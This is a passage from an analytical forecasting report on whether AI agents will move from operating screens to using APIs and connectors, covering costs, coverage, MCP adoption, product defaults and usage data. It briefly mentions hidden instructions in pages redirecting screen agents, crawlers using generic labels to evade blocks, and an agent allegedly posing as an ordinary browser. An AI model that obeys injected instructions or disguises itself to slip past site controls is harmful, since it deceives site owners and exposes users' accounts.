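This calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure at no cost and that the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. It also ignores maintenance and any fee the software's maker charges for API access. The next table changes one or two of the calculation's numbers at a time.

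| Change to the example | Runs to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 288 |
| Building costs $20 | 29 |
| A screen attempt costs $0.11 and succeeds 91.6% of the time | About 3,100 |
| Same cheap screen agent, and building costs $20 | About 310 |
| A failed screen attempt costs 2.5 times as much as a successful one ($0.60) | 218 |
| Maintenance costs $30 a month, with 100 runs a month | 507 |
| Same maintenance, with 40 runs a month | Never |
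| Nobody catches failures in time to retry, and each costs $20 to put right | 79 |
| Same $20 failures, but the API succeeds only 70% of the time | Never |

The fourth row matters most for the forecast. If the cost of building a connector falls by 90% while screen agents become as cheap as Gemini 3.8 Flash on short tasks, the break-even point hardly moves. Coding assistants are making connectors cheaper to build, and people often expect a rapid shift to APIs as a result, but a forecaster also has to track the price of screen agents.

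The row about failed attempts matches a pattern in the step-level study, where the small models' failed attempts ran 2.5 to 2.8 times as long as their successful ones. Estimates of the cost of screen operation based on successful demonstrations will therefore be too low. The last two rows show that when mistakes are expensive, a ten-percentage-point difference in reliability can easily outweigh the whole difference in model fees.

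The break-even point also depends on the model. At the fees and pass rates in the ServiceNow team's tests, a $200 connector would break even after about 53 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 611 with GPT-5.4, whose browser agent was much cheaper. Both figures rest on the optimistic assumption that a failed task will eventually succeed if retried. Some tasks in those tests failed every time on one route, and more attempts would not have helped.

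Which route is cheaper may depend on how often a task comes up. If a connector breaks even after 288 runs, a company that updates 50 orders every working day recovers the cost in six working days, while one that automates a monthly payroll run needs 24 years. Cost alone would therefore push frequent tasks toward APIs and leave many rare ones on the screen, unless a software maker or somebody else has already paid for the connector. The result would look like a takeover by APIs if measured by completed tasks, but like a lasting mixture if measured by types of task.

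### Exploring once and saving the script

Even without an API, a company can cut the cost of repeated work by having an agent learn a procedure on the screen and save it. Zhong and colleagues built a system that explores a website and maps its pages, controls and where each control leads. When given a task, a model uses this map to write a complete program, usually in one planning call, and ordinary software runs it.

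They compared it with Claude Code choosing each browser action as it went, on 655 tasks across four imitation websites. Both used Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Saved map and generated program | Claude Code, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.2% | 82.7% |
| Model cost per task | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Time per task | 27 seconds | 87 seconds |

Exploring a site took between 36 minutes and more than four hours and cost $11.60 to $37.20. The researchers calculate that exploration pays for itself after 39 to 101 tasks. Their figure excludes the cost of a second phase, in which the system attempted one practice task of each type in the benchmark and repaired the map where something failed. Without those repairs, it succeeded on only 73.1% of tasks overall and 55.0% of GitLab tasks. If the repairs cost as much as the exploration, the break-even point would double. The system also did poorly on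 tasks that depend on search results, because it has to choose the search terms before seeing any results.

*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) saves individual procedures instead of a map. The system keeps a small picture of each button the agent clicked, finds the same picture on the current screen, and clicks there. It can swap in new text, such as a different customer's name, but leaves the rest of the procedure fixed. The first run of a task used a median of about 572,000 tokens and took four and a half minutes. Replaying it with GPT-5.5 used about 20,000 tokens and took just over two minutes. Time fell much less than tokens, presumably because the programs still had to open windows and load pages.

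Replays with three different models succeeded 87% to 93% of the time, but the system saves a procedure only after the agent has completed the task, so these rates cover only tasks the agent had already managed once. The researchers changed the screen resolution between runs, which would have defeated a simple recording of mouse positions. They did not test software updates that move the toolbar, and they expect such changes to cause trouble. In a separate check, the system wrongly accepted 11 of 50 starting screens that did not suit the saved procedure. A company that relied on replay would have to re-record procedures as its software changed, much as it would have to maintain a connector.

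Both systems save money without moving any work off the screen. Their scripts press the software's own buttons, so they count as screen operation under the earlier rulings, and the website version goes in the separate tally for browser automation. *WALT* (2025) comes closer to the programmatic route. Its agents explore a website and build reusable tools, some of which put a search or filter directly into the web address instead of clicking through a form.

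If saved procedures become common, APIs could lose much of their cost advantage on frequent, repetitive tasks, where it is now largest. The shift would then be more likely to stall. A stall would also be easy to miss in an agent's log, because Zhao and colleagues package each saved procedure so that an agent can call it like an MCP tool.

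## Estimating how much software agents can reach without the screen

A connector can pay for itself within days and still leave the agent operating the screen, because many office tasks use several programs and one of them may have no API. Coverage, the share of needed operations available through code or an API, limits how much work agents can move off the screen. A forecaster can estimate coverage for one workplace in an afternoon.

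### Counting the operations in one workflow

The estimate starts with a task people really do. The forecaster lists the applications it uses and every operation it needs in each one, including looking things up and checking the result. For each operation, the forecaster marks whether an agent could do it through an API, a command line, an editable file or a connector, and records how often it comes up.

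Here is an invented office setting up a new employee.

| Step | Application | Route without the screen | Uses per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the signed contract | Shared drive | API | 1 |
| Create an email account | Email | API | 1 |
| Add the person to the staff directory | Directory | API | 1 |
| Create a chat account | Team chat | API | 1 |
| Add the person to chat channels | Team chat | API | 6 |
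| Share folders | Shared drive | API | 4 |
| Book introductory meetings | Calendar | API or connector | 3 |
| Order a laptop | Company catalogue | API | 1 |
| Update the headcount | Spreadsheet | API or file edit | 1 |
| Enter bank and tax details | Old payroll program | None | 1 |

Nine of the ten steps have an API, so coverage is 90%, or 95% (19 of 20) when weighted by use. But an agent can't set up any employee without the screen, because the remaining step handles pay and every employee has to be paid. The earlier question about real work counts only tasks that programmatic operation completes alone, so every one of these setups would count against the shift.

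When agents can reach 90% of operations without the screen, the share of tasks they can finish that way depends on how the missing operations are distributed. Suppose there are 100 tasks of ten operations each, and 100 of the 1,000 operations are out of reach. Agents can finish none of the tasks off screen if each task contains one missing operation, but 90 if all the missing operations fall in the same ten tasks. If the missing operations were scattered at random, agents could finish about 35 tasks (0.9^10 of the total).

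In practice, gaps in API coverage tend to cluster, because some programs have a good API and others have none. The number of tasks an agent can do without the screen then depends on how many require a program that lacks a good API. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 64.8% of tasks require at least two applications or services. If each application had an independent 80% chance of being fully reachable without the screen, an agent could do 80% of one-application tasks that way but only 51% of tasks that need three.

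The estimate should also weight tasks by how long they take. Suppose an office books 300 meetings a month at two minutes each, enters 80 invoices at six minutes each and makes 20 payroll changes at 18 minutes each, and only payroll lacks an API. Agents can reach 95% of those tasks without the screen, but those tasks take up only 75% of the hours (18 of 24).

A tick in the "API" column can also overstate what an agent can reach. Zhu and Cai distinguish action coverage, meaning which tools and applications an agent can operate, from assurance, which includes authorization, checking and recovery. The table would be more useful with one column for whether this agent has permission to use the route and another for whether anyone has tried it on real data.

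Operations that only read information deserve their own rows, even though they change nothing. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, tested agents on 368 tasks in eight desktop applications. When they forbade the commands that inspect a file's contents but allowed every editing command, the success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, and on spreadsheets it fell by 30 points. One agent had to turn a chair to face a table in the 3D program Blender but couldn't check which way the chair was facing. It rotated the chair by 180 degrees, received a message that the command had worked, and left the chair facing the wrong way. Some software also lacks functions for reading certain settings. The mapping program QGIS, for example, has a function that sets the angle of a fill pattern but no matching function that reads it back.

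### Two figures for work in general

Nobody can list every operation in every office, so the share that agents can reach without the screen has to be estimated. Li (2026) writes in *The Case for GUI Agents* that coding agents handle "roughly 80% of the most common, predictable, API-accessible tasks" but offers no data for the figure. Li runs Simular, a company that sells a screen-operating agent.

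The sentence has at least two readings. It could mean that 80% of all common tasks are accessible by API and coding agents handle them, or that coding agents handle 80% of whichever tasks an API can reach. If APIs reached 60% of tasks, the second reading would put coding agents at 48% of all tasks. Elsewhere in the essay the 80% refers to "important tasks", a third denominator. Conceding so much to coding agents is compatible with Li's commercial interest, because the essay goes on to argue that the remaining tasks tend to include the most valuable work, which is what Simular sells. A forecaster should treat the 80% as one executive's impression.

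*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as simulating how plastic fills a mould or turning an orchestral recording into a printed score. Graphical software is listed as the main tool for 34% of its roughly 150 public tasks. With a sample of that size, sampling error alone is about 7.6 percentage points either way.

The way the researchers chose the tasks is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the 34% to office work:

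- They published only about a tenth of their 1,490 tasks. They did check that the public tasks resemble the rest.
- Experts submitted projects they had already completed, which favours work that people can share and are proud of.
- The benchmark leaves out occupations whose core work isn't digital, and it spreads its tasks over 55 fields without weighting them by how many people do the work.
- Every task needs an output that software can check, or at least a clear scoring guide.
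- A task has to take an expert substantial time, so the short clerical jobs that fill many working days don't qualify.

Naming a graphical program as the main tool also doesn't prove that the task needs the screen. Blender is graphical, but Python scripts can control it. And a task whose main tool is a spreadsheet library might still include a web form that has to be filled in on screen. So the 34% is closer to an estimate of how often professionals would use a screen, and the share of work that needs one could be higher or lower.

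Sun and colleagues gave every agent in the main comparison tools for clicking and typing, but most agents attempted the graphical tasks with shell commands. They usually failed, and the best agent passed 24% of the tasks, so these attempts don't show that scripts could do the work or that coverage is better than 34% implies. When the researchers examined failures by Claude Code with Opus 4.7, they attributed about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They also noticed agents writing improvised scripts where an expert would have opened specialist software.

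### What is widening access

MCP has grown very quickly, but most measures of its growth are weak evidence of how much software agents can reach through it. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for November. Developers and their machines download MCP's software development kits more than 700 million times a month, up from about 90 million a year earlier, and Claude users can choose from more than 10,000 connectors.

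Download counts overstate how much MCP is used, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly and some developers get MCP without asking for it. In a conference talk summarised by the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra pointed out that OpenAI's agent kit and the popular agent-building toolkit LangChain both install it automatically.

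Servers are also hard to count. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites directories that listed between 21,000 and 23,000 public servers in 2026, but directories can't count the ones that companies run internally. The official registry returned 257,748 entries on 15 November, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, but it creates a new entry for every version of a server. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) counted 78,140 servers on 5 December after removing the duplicates. Only 24,806 of those name a package with measurable installs, and ten packages account for 65% of all the measured installs.

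That concentration matters more for the forecast than the total. Ten thousand new servers for obscure services, or for services that already had one, would barely change what an accountant's agent can reach. Some servers also work by clicking through a browser, which counts as screen operation under the earlier rulings.

Calls are a better sign of real use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, which means they nearly doubled each month on average (98^(1/7) ≈ 1.9). The foundation gives no starting number, so the calls could still be a small part of what ChatGPT's agents do. Growth at that rate also can't last long. Still, an increase this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that connectors go unused.

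Some software makers now expect agents to bypass their screens. The industry calls a product that works without its own interface "headless". DeveloperZine's *AIエージェントの入口はMCPかCLIかAPIか？*, a Japanese guide for product teams, starts from the premise that a product's value is moving from its screens to its APIs and data. At Salesforce, which makes customer-records software used by many sales teams, Evans, the executive in charge of AI, predicts that employees will ask an agent for what they need and the agent will reach the applications through APIs. Salesforce sells those agents, and the prediction doesn't establish that every button in its product has an equivalent API call today. A product's API documentation is much more useful for estimating coverage than its executives' essays. Even official support can be incomplete. Google's own Calendar connector, for example, can't share a calendar.

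WebMCP, a proposed web standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft have worked on, would let a web page declare functions such as "add to basket" for an agent in the user's browser to call. The page can reuse its existing code and the user is already logged in, so the site's owner doesn't have to build a separate API. These calls would count as programmatic if they reach the site's functions directly. But each owner would have to add the declarations, and a shop that doesn't want to deal with agents has no reason to add them.

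### Can coding agents build what is missing?

If software makers are slow to add commands, a coding agent could write them instead. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes the best-known attempt. The agent looks for a way to work with a program without its windows, such as a scripting language, a readable file format or an existing command-line tool, and matches the program's buttons to it. The agent then wraps this in commands, tests them by opening the files they produce, and adds a skill that explains them to other agents. In June 2026 the project's catalogue had 65 of these wrappers and 18 command-line tools from other developers.

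Blender was relatively easy to wrap because it already has a complete Python interface. An agent types a command such as "add a cube", the wrapper records it in a plain text description of the scene, and Blender itself renders an image from that description. The card game Slay the Spire II was much harder. Its state exists only inside the running game, so the developers wrote a modification that runs inside it, reads the player's cards and accepts commands like `play-card`. For some actions, the modification triggers the game's own buttons, so the wrapper still relies partly on the interface it was supposed to replace.

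A wrapper may cover most of a program or very little of it. Wu and colleagues used CLI-Anything to generate interfaces for their eight applications and gave them to an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly cheap model. They also built a rival generator, ANIS, which queries the running application for its functions, tries each one, and keeps only those whose effects persist after the file is saved and reopened.

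| Interface | Tasks passed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own programming interface | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with ten combined commands added | 74.5% | 21,200 |

The agent had three attempts at each task and needed only one success, so these rates are higher than a user would see on a first try. Missing commands caused 98.7% of the failures with CLI-Anything, which fits the incomplete skills that Zhou and colleagues found in their tests. Wu and colleagues were comparing CLI-Anything with their own system, but their result is still a strong reason not to tick every box in the table just because a catalogue lists the application.

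An agent that wrote code against the application's existing interface (the first row) already passed 68.5% of the tasks, and ANIS added only four to six points. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, passed 77.4% without any generated commands. In Blender and the design program FreeCAD, ANIS did worse than the existing interface, partly because it rejected operations that work only after some other object has been set up. Across these eight programs, ANIS mostly made existing access more efficient, cutting token use by about three-quarters.

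All eight are open-source programs that outside code can control. Wu and colleagues note that most desktop applications have no general-purpose command line, and Yang and colleagues concede that agents may still need to operate the screen for software that exposes only a compiled program or hidden state. A generator can't collect functions that a program doesn't expose. Hosted services are even harder to reach without the screen, because the important code runs on the owner's computers and the owner decides which requests to accept.

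Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. ANIS took between 17 and 36 hours per application, using Claude Opus 4.8. Wu and colleagues don't give a price, but if one run cost $1,000, a single office would recover the money after about 1,440 tasks, at the saving of $0.694 per task in the earlier break-even example. If 1,000 offices used the same program and shared the result, they would recover it after one or two tasks each.

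Ordinary software updates also help, even when they aren't designed for agents. Wu and colleagues ran the same tasks on four releases each of six applications, and agents did better on the newest release than on the oldest in every case. In QGIS, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 41% to 69% between versions 3.10 and 3.44, as the program's toolbox grew from 272 operations to 440.

Coding agents should therefore change the forecast a lot for popular desktop software that already has a scripting interface or a readable file format, where coverage could rise within months of somebody deciding to do the work. They should change it less for a company's internal applications, because the company has to pay for all the work itself, although it does control the code. They may hardly change it for services hosted by others. A coding agent can often work out which requests a website sends to its server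 and imitate them, but the website's owner can change those requests without notice and may object.

### What keeps agents out

Several obstacles have nothing to do with whether a function exists. They affect the two routes differently.

| Limit | Code and APIs | Screen operation |
|---|---|---|
| Old software with no API | Blocked, unless the agent can edit the program's files | Little effect |
| An API that omits some operations | Blocked for those operations | Little effect |
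| API fees and rate limits | Heavy use becomes slow or expensive | No direct effect |
| Bot detection, including puzzles meant to stop programs | Little effect on approved API calls | Blocked or interrupted |
| Terms that forbid automated use | The owner can cancel the agent's access key | The owner can close the user's account or sue |
| Security rules on logins and approvals | Blocked if nobody will issue a key | Blocked if nobody will share a login |

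The first three push work towards the screen. A rate limit can rule out an API as effectively as a missing function. In May 2025 Slack, the team-chat service, limited new commercial apps from outside its marketplace to one request a minute for reading a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate an agent needs about five and a half hours to read 5,000 messages. Slack exempted apps that a company builds for itself, so the same API could be marked usable in one office's table and unusable in another's.

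Li argues that screen agents can get around API restrictions because they use a site as a person would. The essay quotes an investor, Anish Acharya, who expects computer use to benefit "hostile integrators", companies that connect to a product against its owner's wishes. But owners can also block screen agents. XLANG Lab built its own copies of websites for *OSWorld 2.0* partly to avoid the anti-bot systems on the real ones. That was sensible for a benchmark, but the scores therefore leave out an obstacle that agents meet on the live web. The share of software that agents can reach through the screen can't be assumed to be 100%, so it needs to be estimated along with the share they can reach through APIs.

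The law may settle some of this. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for a customer. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission while passing itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and needs only the user's permission. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and an appeals court soon put it on hold. Banks had a similar dispute with apps that logged in as the banks' customers.

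If the user's consent is enough, screen agents can still use sites that offer no API, and those sites lose some of their power to charge for one. If the site must also agree, an agent needs the owner's permission whether it uses the screen or an API. Owners that want agents' business would then probably prefer to offer an API, where they can identify agents and set limits, while other owners could block both kinds of agent, leaving people to do the shopping themselves.

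Inside a company, the security team makes a similar decision. With an API, it can often issue a key that lets an agent read invoices but not pay them. An agent clicking in an employee's account can usually do whatever the employee can. Zhu and Cai warn that hidden instructions in a page or document can redirect an agent that controls a mouse and keyboard, which is a good reason to refuse it a login to the accounts system.

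Connectors don't remove the worry, though. Zhu and Cai conclude that MCP makes tools easier to connect but doesn't establish that anyone can safely delegate work through them. TinyFish, a web-agent company, noted in a 2026 newsletter that MCP still had no specification for audit trails or company-wide single sign-on. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, doesn't list a standard audit trail among the July release's main changes.

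Permissions can alter an estimate as much as missing APIs do. Suppose the security team in the office with 24 hours of monthly work lets agents read invoices but not enter them. Coverage falls from 75% of the hours to 42% (10 of 24). If the rule also applies to clicking, people keep the eight hours of invoice work. The forecast question counts only the work that agents do, so those hours drop out of the total. Agents would then do ten hours through the calendar's API and six on the payroll screen, for a programmatic share of about 63%.

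## Reading the evidence from products and usage

Coverage limits how much work agents can do without the screen. How close they come to that limit depends on the products people use, and evidence about those products varies in strength. An announcement proves only that a route, such as an API, exists. A product's default setting shows which route an agent tries first, usage logs show which one it took, and outcome records show which one led to finished work.

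Product announcements, default settings, logs of first attempts and records of completed tasks can easily lead to different conclusions. Agents might try a payroll program's new connector first every time, hit an error halfway through and finish the job by clicking. The announcement, the default and the log of first attempts would all suggest that APIs had taken over payroll, but the completed tasks would count as mixed API and screen use.

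Counting launches can overstate the progress of screen operation, because companies withdraw some products and few people may know about others. OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025). Furze, a consultant, notes that OpenAI later retired it and moved its features into the ChatGPT desktop app. He also says he has yet to meet anyone who knows that Microsoft's Edge browser has a similar agent, though the people he has met are a tiny sample.

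### Which route products try first

In March 2026, heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code* reported that Claude looks for a connector first and operates the screen only when there isn't one. Anthropic's documentation confirms this and adds steps in between. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the order for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, as connector, browser, then screen. In May 2026, Anthropic listed four steps, including shell commands, for its programming agent, Claude Code.

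Other companies give similar advice, but most leave more of the choice to the user or developer.

| Product | How it chooses a route | Who enables screen operation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Connector, then browser, then screen | The user |
| Claude Code | MCP server, then shell command, then browser, then screen | The user |
| OpenAI's Codex | OpenAI advises using a plugin or MCP server where the app has one | The user |
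| Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Whoever builds the agent chooses its tools | The builder |
| Google's Gemini API | The developer adds the screen tool and any other functions | The developer |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub presents the screen as a way to reach more software, including programs with no API | The user, unless the organisation disables it |

Both Claude products would count as YES on the earlier question about whether products try an API or connector before the screen by default. Codex is less clear. OpenAI recommends structured integrations for reading data and for repeatable work, and the screen for tasks that an agent has to inspect or operate visually. But users can request the screen directly by typing "@Computer", and one example in OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* is copying interview notes from a Mac's Notes app into a recruiting system.

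Microsoft and Google mostly supply parts for other people's agents. Microsoft describes screen operation as a tool for systems that have no API, and in its launch announcement it also suggests the tool for tasks that depend on what is visible, such as reading a chart. Google lets developers combine its screen tool with their own functions. A forecaster can't say whether either kit uses screens or code by default, so the forecasting question should name finished agents that companies have built with these kits.

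A default order also doesn't show how often an agent reaches each step. Suppose a Cowork user works with ten services, seven of which have connectors, but has set up only three of those connectors. Claude can start with a connector for those three services and has to use a browser or the screen for the rest. Even where a connector exists, Anthropic says only that Claude "typically" prefers the fastest method. Two of Cowork's three steps also count as screen operation, because the earlier rulings include browser automation. Anthropic has been improving browser automation too. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* introduced a built-in browser for jobs such as working through a portal that has no connector, which previously required an extension in the user's own Chrome.

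Restrictions on the last step, screen control, may matter more than the order. Anthropic doesn't offer Cowork's screen control on its Team and Enterprise plans, which many offices would buy. In Claude Code, screen control was unavailable in May when the agent ran non-interactively, as it might overnight. If companies move more work to unattended agents while such restrictions remain, the programmatic share will rise even without new APIs.

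Some clicks in these products would look like programmatic calls in a log. Claude Code controls the screen through an MCP server called "computer-use", and Google's model requests a click by returning a function call.

### GitHub Copilot gets access to the screen

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant, so it already did most of its work through files and commands. On 1 October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview that lets Copilot operate desktop programs on macOS and Windows. It can click, type, scroll and drag, including in old software with no API, command line or MCP integration. Users must turn the feature on, and Copilot asks for approval before controlling an app.

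The feature was still in preview four weeks later, when GitHub (2026) announced a larger set of changes to the Copilot app. In the same release, GitHub promoted connected tools such as Slack and the design program Figma, which Copilot can use to research a request or draft a specification. GitHub was therefore adding to both routes at once.

Suppose a team gave Copilot 1,000 tasks in September, and it did them all programmatically. In November it did 1,200 tasks programmatically and another 300, mostly expense reports, on the screen. The programmatic share fell from 100% to 80%, although programmatic use grew by a fifth. If people used to do those 300 tasks by hand, no work moved from code to the screen, but a chart showing only the shares would suggest that some had.

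To avoid this mistake, a forecaster needs the number of tasks on each route as well as the shares, and some idea of who did the new tasks before. If an agent starts filing expense reports by operating a screen, that is evidence of a move back to the screen if an agent previously filed them through an API, but evidence that agents are doing more work if an employee filed them.

The Copilot release best fits a lasting mixture, but the other two outcomes are still possible. GitHub or its customers might later build connectors for the software that Copilot now clicks through, so that it uses the screen less and less. Or clicking might work well enough that nobody builds them. Neither announcement says how many people have turned the feature on, so for now the release shows only that the feature exists and is off by default. A later report that the same expense forms had moved to a connector,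 or had stayed on the screen for a year after one became available, would be much more informative.

### What the usage figures count

Usage data should be better evidence than any of this, but the published figures mostly describe what kind of work agents do, not whether they do it through screens or through code and APIs. Anthropic has released two large analyses of its own users. *Measuring agent autonomy* examined customers of its public API and users of Claude Code, and a later report from its economic researchers covered only Claude Code. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked public MCP tools and compared them with other companies' data, including figures for Perplexity's Comet browser.

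| Users or tools | Sample or unit | Period | What the figures miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API customers | 998,481 tool calls | Published early 2026 | Whole jobs, since the data shows calls individually |
| Claude Code users, first study | 500,000 interactive sessions | Published early 2026 | Work outside Claude Code |
| Claude Code users, second study | About 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people | October 2025 to April 2026 | Unattended runs, and work outside Claude Code |
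| Comet users | Shares of usage and of users | July to October 2025 | Work outside that browser |
| Public MCP tools | Monthly downloads of 177,000 tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | Private tools, and how often agents call each tool |
| ChatGPT users' MCP calls | Growth in calls | January to August 2026 | The starting number, and other kinds of action |

The best-known result is that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates this result, because the other half of the calls are spread thinly across other fields. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* puts customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce at a few percentage points each. A field with 3% of Anthropic's sample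 would still contribute about 30,000 calls, enough to estimate how many used code or APIs rather than a screen if somebody labelled them by route.

Coding could easily distort a programmatic share measured across all agents. Suppose 95% of coding calls and 40% of other calls are programmatic. If coding makes up half of all calls, the overall programmatic share is 67.5%. If coding grows to 70% of calls, the overall share rises to 78.5%, even though the share within each group hasn't changed. The earlier question about real work excludes software development for this reason.

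Even if every company labelled its logs perfectly, the results would differ across the three groups of users, largely because the route an agent takes depends on the product. Claude Code users have chosen a tool that works through files and a terminal. Comet is a browser, so its users' agents are likely to work through web pages. API customers are often businesses that have built their own agents, and a few that repeat one job thousands of times a day can dominate a count of calls.

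The Comet figures are harder to generalise because Perplexity announced the browser in July 2025, so the data covers its first few months and the people most eager to try it. The second Claude Code study averages only about 1.7 sessions per person, so it gives a broad picture of users but little information about how any one person's habits change. In the same study, the estimated value of a typical task, based on comparisons with freelance job postings, rose by about 25% over seven months. If agents are taking on more valuable work, a change in their programmatic share could come from the new tasks rather than from a different way of doing the old ones.

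The units differ too. The comparison in *How are AI agents used?* includes data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That data covers May to November 2025 and is measured in tokens, so a forecaster can't average it with Comet's shares of users or MCP's downloads.

Screen operation could also have grown rapidly while ChatGPT users' MCP calls rose 98-fold. If their agents made 1,000 screen actions for every ten MCP calls in January, and screen actions then quadrupled, there would be 4,000 screen actions for every 980 MCP calls by August. Screen actions would have fallen from 99% to 80% of the combined total.

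### Agents that look like people

Website and API traffic includes visits from every company's agents, so it could avoid the bias of relying on one AI company's customers, but a site often can't tell which visitors are agents. A program usually sends an identifying label, called a user-agent string, when it requests a page. Perplexity publishes the labels for its crawler and for visits it makes on a user's behalf. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that undeclared Perplexity crawlers used generic labels to get around blocks. Amazon's similar complaint, that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, led to the lawsuit described earlier.

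An agent that clicks in the user's own browser may be even harder to spot, because it uses the same browser and login as the person. An API call normally comes with a key or other credential that identifies the program. Traffic counts are therefore likely to miss more screen operation than API use. If agents place 600 orders through a shop's API and 600 through its web pages, but the shop recognises only half of the web orders as coming from agents, it will calculate the API share of agent orders as 67% instead of 50%.

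Counting requests instead of orders would cause an error in the other direction, because loading one web page can produce dozens of requests, while an API may need only one to place an order. Crawlers that collect pages for search engines or model training would add more web traffic without doing any task for a user. A useful traffic study would need to count completed orders and test its detection method on visits researchers made with known agents.

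Traffic counts also leave out any use of desktop software that runs on a single computer. When an agent fills in a form in an old accounting program, only the company that provides the agent or the office that uses it could have a record.

### How solved is computer use in routine work?

In September 2026, after trying Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Furze judged that computer use is mostly solved. His judgement deserves some weight because he uses these products for his own work. He regularly has Claude operate Chrome to manage parts of his website, update course materials and do business administration. Somebody would probably notice if it failed at any of these jobs.

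But his routine is also evidence that people keep using code even when agents operate screens well. The agent he uses most is Claude Code, which runs on a Mac mini without a monitor and which he usually controls from his phone. He uses code or APIs for much of his work and the browser when the work is on a website. If other people work the same way, agents would still mix the two even after they could operate screens perfectly.

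Furze predicted in February 2025 that every major browser and operating system would offer an assistant like OpenAI's Operator within a year. He treats the launches that followed as support for the prediction, and they do support it as a forecast about availability. But Atlas and the little-known agent in Edge suggest that a similar forecast about use would have been less accurate.

Tests of commercial browser agents on office-style work are much less encouraging than his examples. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) benchmarks agents on gathering information from the web and presenting it. Perplexity's Comet completed 12.0% of the document tasks and none of the slide tasks, and many of its outputs were unusable. Comet was running Claude Opus 4.7, which completed no tasks in a research harness, so some of Comet's success came from Perplexity's software.

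*CAP* (2026) tested five commercial agents on jobs that involve several websites. Comet made the most progress, with an average partial completion of 48.0%, but it fully completed only 6.0% of the tasks. All five did worse on tasks that were hard to read from the page than on tasks that required complicated actions. Better clicking alone would not fix that, but an API could help where it returned the information as text. Older benchmark scores may also predict little about performance on these jobs. Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, reported 89.1% on the WebVoyager test in 2024, but it averaged only 15.0% partial completion on *CAP* when running GPT-5.

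These results can't refute Furze directly, because Opus 4.7 is older than the models he tried. Fable 5.1's completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 was about 2.3 times that of Opus 4.7 (41.7% against 18.2%), although Anthropic had modified the tasks for the newer model. Applying the same ratio to Comet's 12.0% gives a crude estimate of about 27%. A rerun with a current model might do much better, but the score would have to improve several times over before an office could hand over such documents without checking them.

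Anthropic's guidance is more recent and more relevant to routine work. In November 2026 the company still described Cowork's screen control as a beta that "may struggle with complex multi-step workflows". It strongly advised against using the feature to manage financial accounts, handle contracts, process medical information or work in apps that contain other people's personal data. This advice rules out a lot of ordinary office work, though a company has legal reasons to be cautious and its help pages may lag behind its models.

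Anthropic's advice rules out the payroll step in the earlier example of setting up a new employee, which was the only step that needed the screen. An office that followed the advice would have its agent do the other nine steps and leave payroll to a person. An office on a Team or Enterprise plan would have to do this.

The actions agents take today are also poor evidence about work like payroll. *Measuring agent autonomy* found that most were low-risk and reversible, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent's success at renaming files or drafting a web page doesn't show that people would trust it with salaries.

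Furze is probably right about short jobs that a person can check, but the evidence for unattended routine work is much weaker. Agents' skill at operating screens may therefore already be reducing demand for connectors to expense software, but probably not for connectors to payroll software, because users can't yet safely leave an agent to click through the monthly run.

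## Using earlier moves from screen automation to APIs as a base rate

The big AI companies only began selling agents that operate screens in late 2024, so usage data can't yet show how long a shift to APIs takes. Earlier moves from screen automation to APIs can provide a rough base rate, which is how often, or how fast, similar changes happened before. A forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts for whatever is different this time.

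### Choosing comparable cases

The base rate depends heavily on which past changes count as similar. In a good comparison for this forecast, software operated another program's screen, an API could do the same job, and somebody measured the share of work done each way at two dates. The spread of smartphones would not meet the first condition, because it was a change in what people used.

It is best to choose the cases before looking up how long each move took, because forecasters tend to remember the moves that were completed. Suppose that APIs reached half of all use within three years in two cases out of five, and never reached it in the other three. A forecaster who looked only at the two successes would expect APIs to reach half of all use within three years, but the base rate for that is only 40%.

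The two cases are access to bank data, which has the better figures, and robotic process automation in offices. The move to APIs was probably faster than usual for bank data, because regulators wanted to end screen automation and collected the figures for that reason. Most office software has no regulator pushing it towards APIs.

### How bank data moved in the United States

Budgeting apps need their users' balances and transactions. For years most of them relied on screen scraping, in which the customer hands over a bank password and software logs in as the customer and copies the data from the bank's web pages. The alternative is to request the data through an API. Some bank APIs still require the customer's password, while newer ones accept a digital token.

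The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered several aggregators, the companies that connect apps to banks, to report how they got their data. CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2023) gives these shares of all attempts to access an account:

| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
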